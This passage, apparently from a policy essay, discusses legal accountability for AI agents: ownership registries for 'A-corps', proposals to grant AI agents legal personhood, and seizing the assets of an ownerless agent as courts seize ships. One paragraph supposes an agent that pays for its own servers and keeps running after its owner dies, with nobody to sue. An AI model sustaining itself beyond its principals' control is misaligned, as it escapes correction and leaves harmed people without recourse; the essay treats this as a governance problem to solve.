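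An A-corp registry would need the kind of ownership disclosure that the United States has just abandoned. *How to Count AIs* cites the Corporate Transparency Act as a model for its rule that identifiable humans must own every A-corp. If an anonymous Delaware company could own one instead, the registry would not show who was behind that company. But if only humans could be owners, a manufacturer could not directly own the A-corp that buys for it, and the manufacturer's shareholders might have to be listed in the registry. Under either rule, the registered owner could still be someone paid to stand in for the real one.

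### Making the agent itself a legal person

Hadfield and Koh's first route to accountability is to register a responsible human or company. Their second is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names. An A-corp is a cautious version of the second route, because the company rather than the agent is the legal person, and it always has human owners.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the question. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In 2019 an EU expert group advised against a separate legal personality for AI, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the EU has withdrawn the idea.

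Personhood would be most useful for an agent without an owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the shipowner is out of reach. A court could similarly take the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

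But a court can seize property without making it a legal person. Alexander and colleagues discuss *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, an 1828 case that was formally against the wine. Such cases let a court decide who gets property when its owner is absent or unknown, but they don't make the property responsible for anything. A court could take an ownerless agent's money in the same way if someone, such as a stablecoin issuer, could freeze it.

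A common objection is that an AI system is not conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) replies that corporations are not conscious either, and that legal personhood exists for practical purposes such as organising liability and holding assets. This is a good answer for commercial law, but it makes the practical objections more important.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that personhood could let humans "hide behind synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a victim to sue the car, which would be pointless if the car owned nothing. Corporations can abuse limited liability too, but a court can usually trace their decisions to the humans who make them up. *Operational Agency* adds that nobody can jail an AI system.

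Chesterman would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. This position is closer to the A-corp proposal than it appears, because Chesterman would accept companies for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and followed the rules for other companies. The manufacturer's €60,000 A-corp might meet those conditions and still leave the distributor €180,000 short.

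Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. The manufacturer would then probably owe the full €480,000 itself, and the distributor would need to check the manufacturer's finances rather than the buying agent's.
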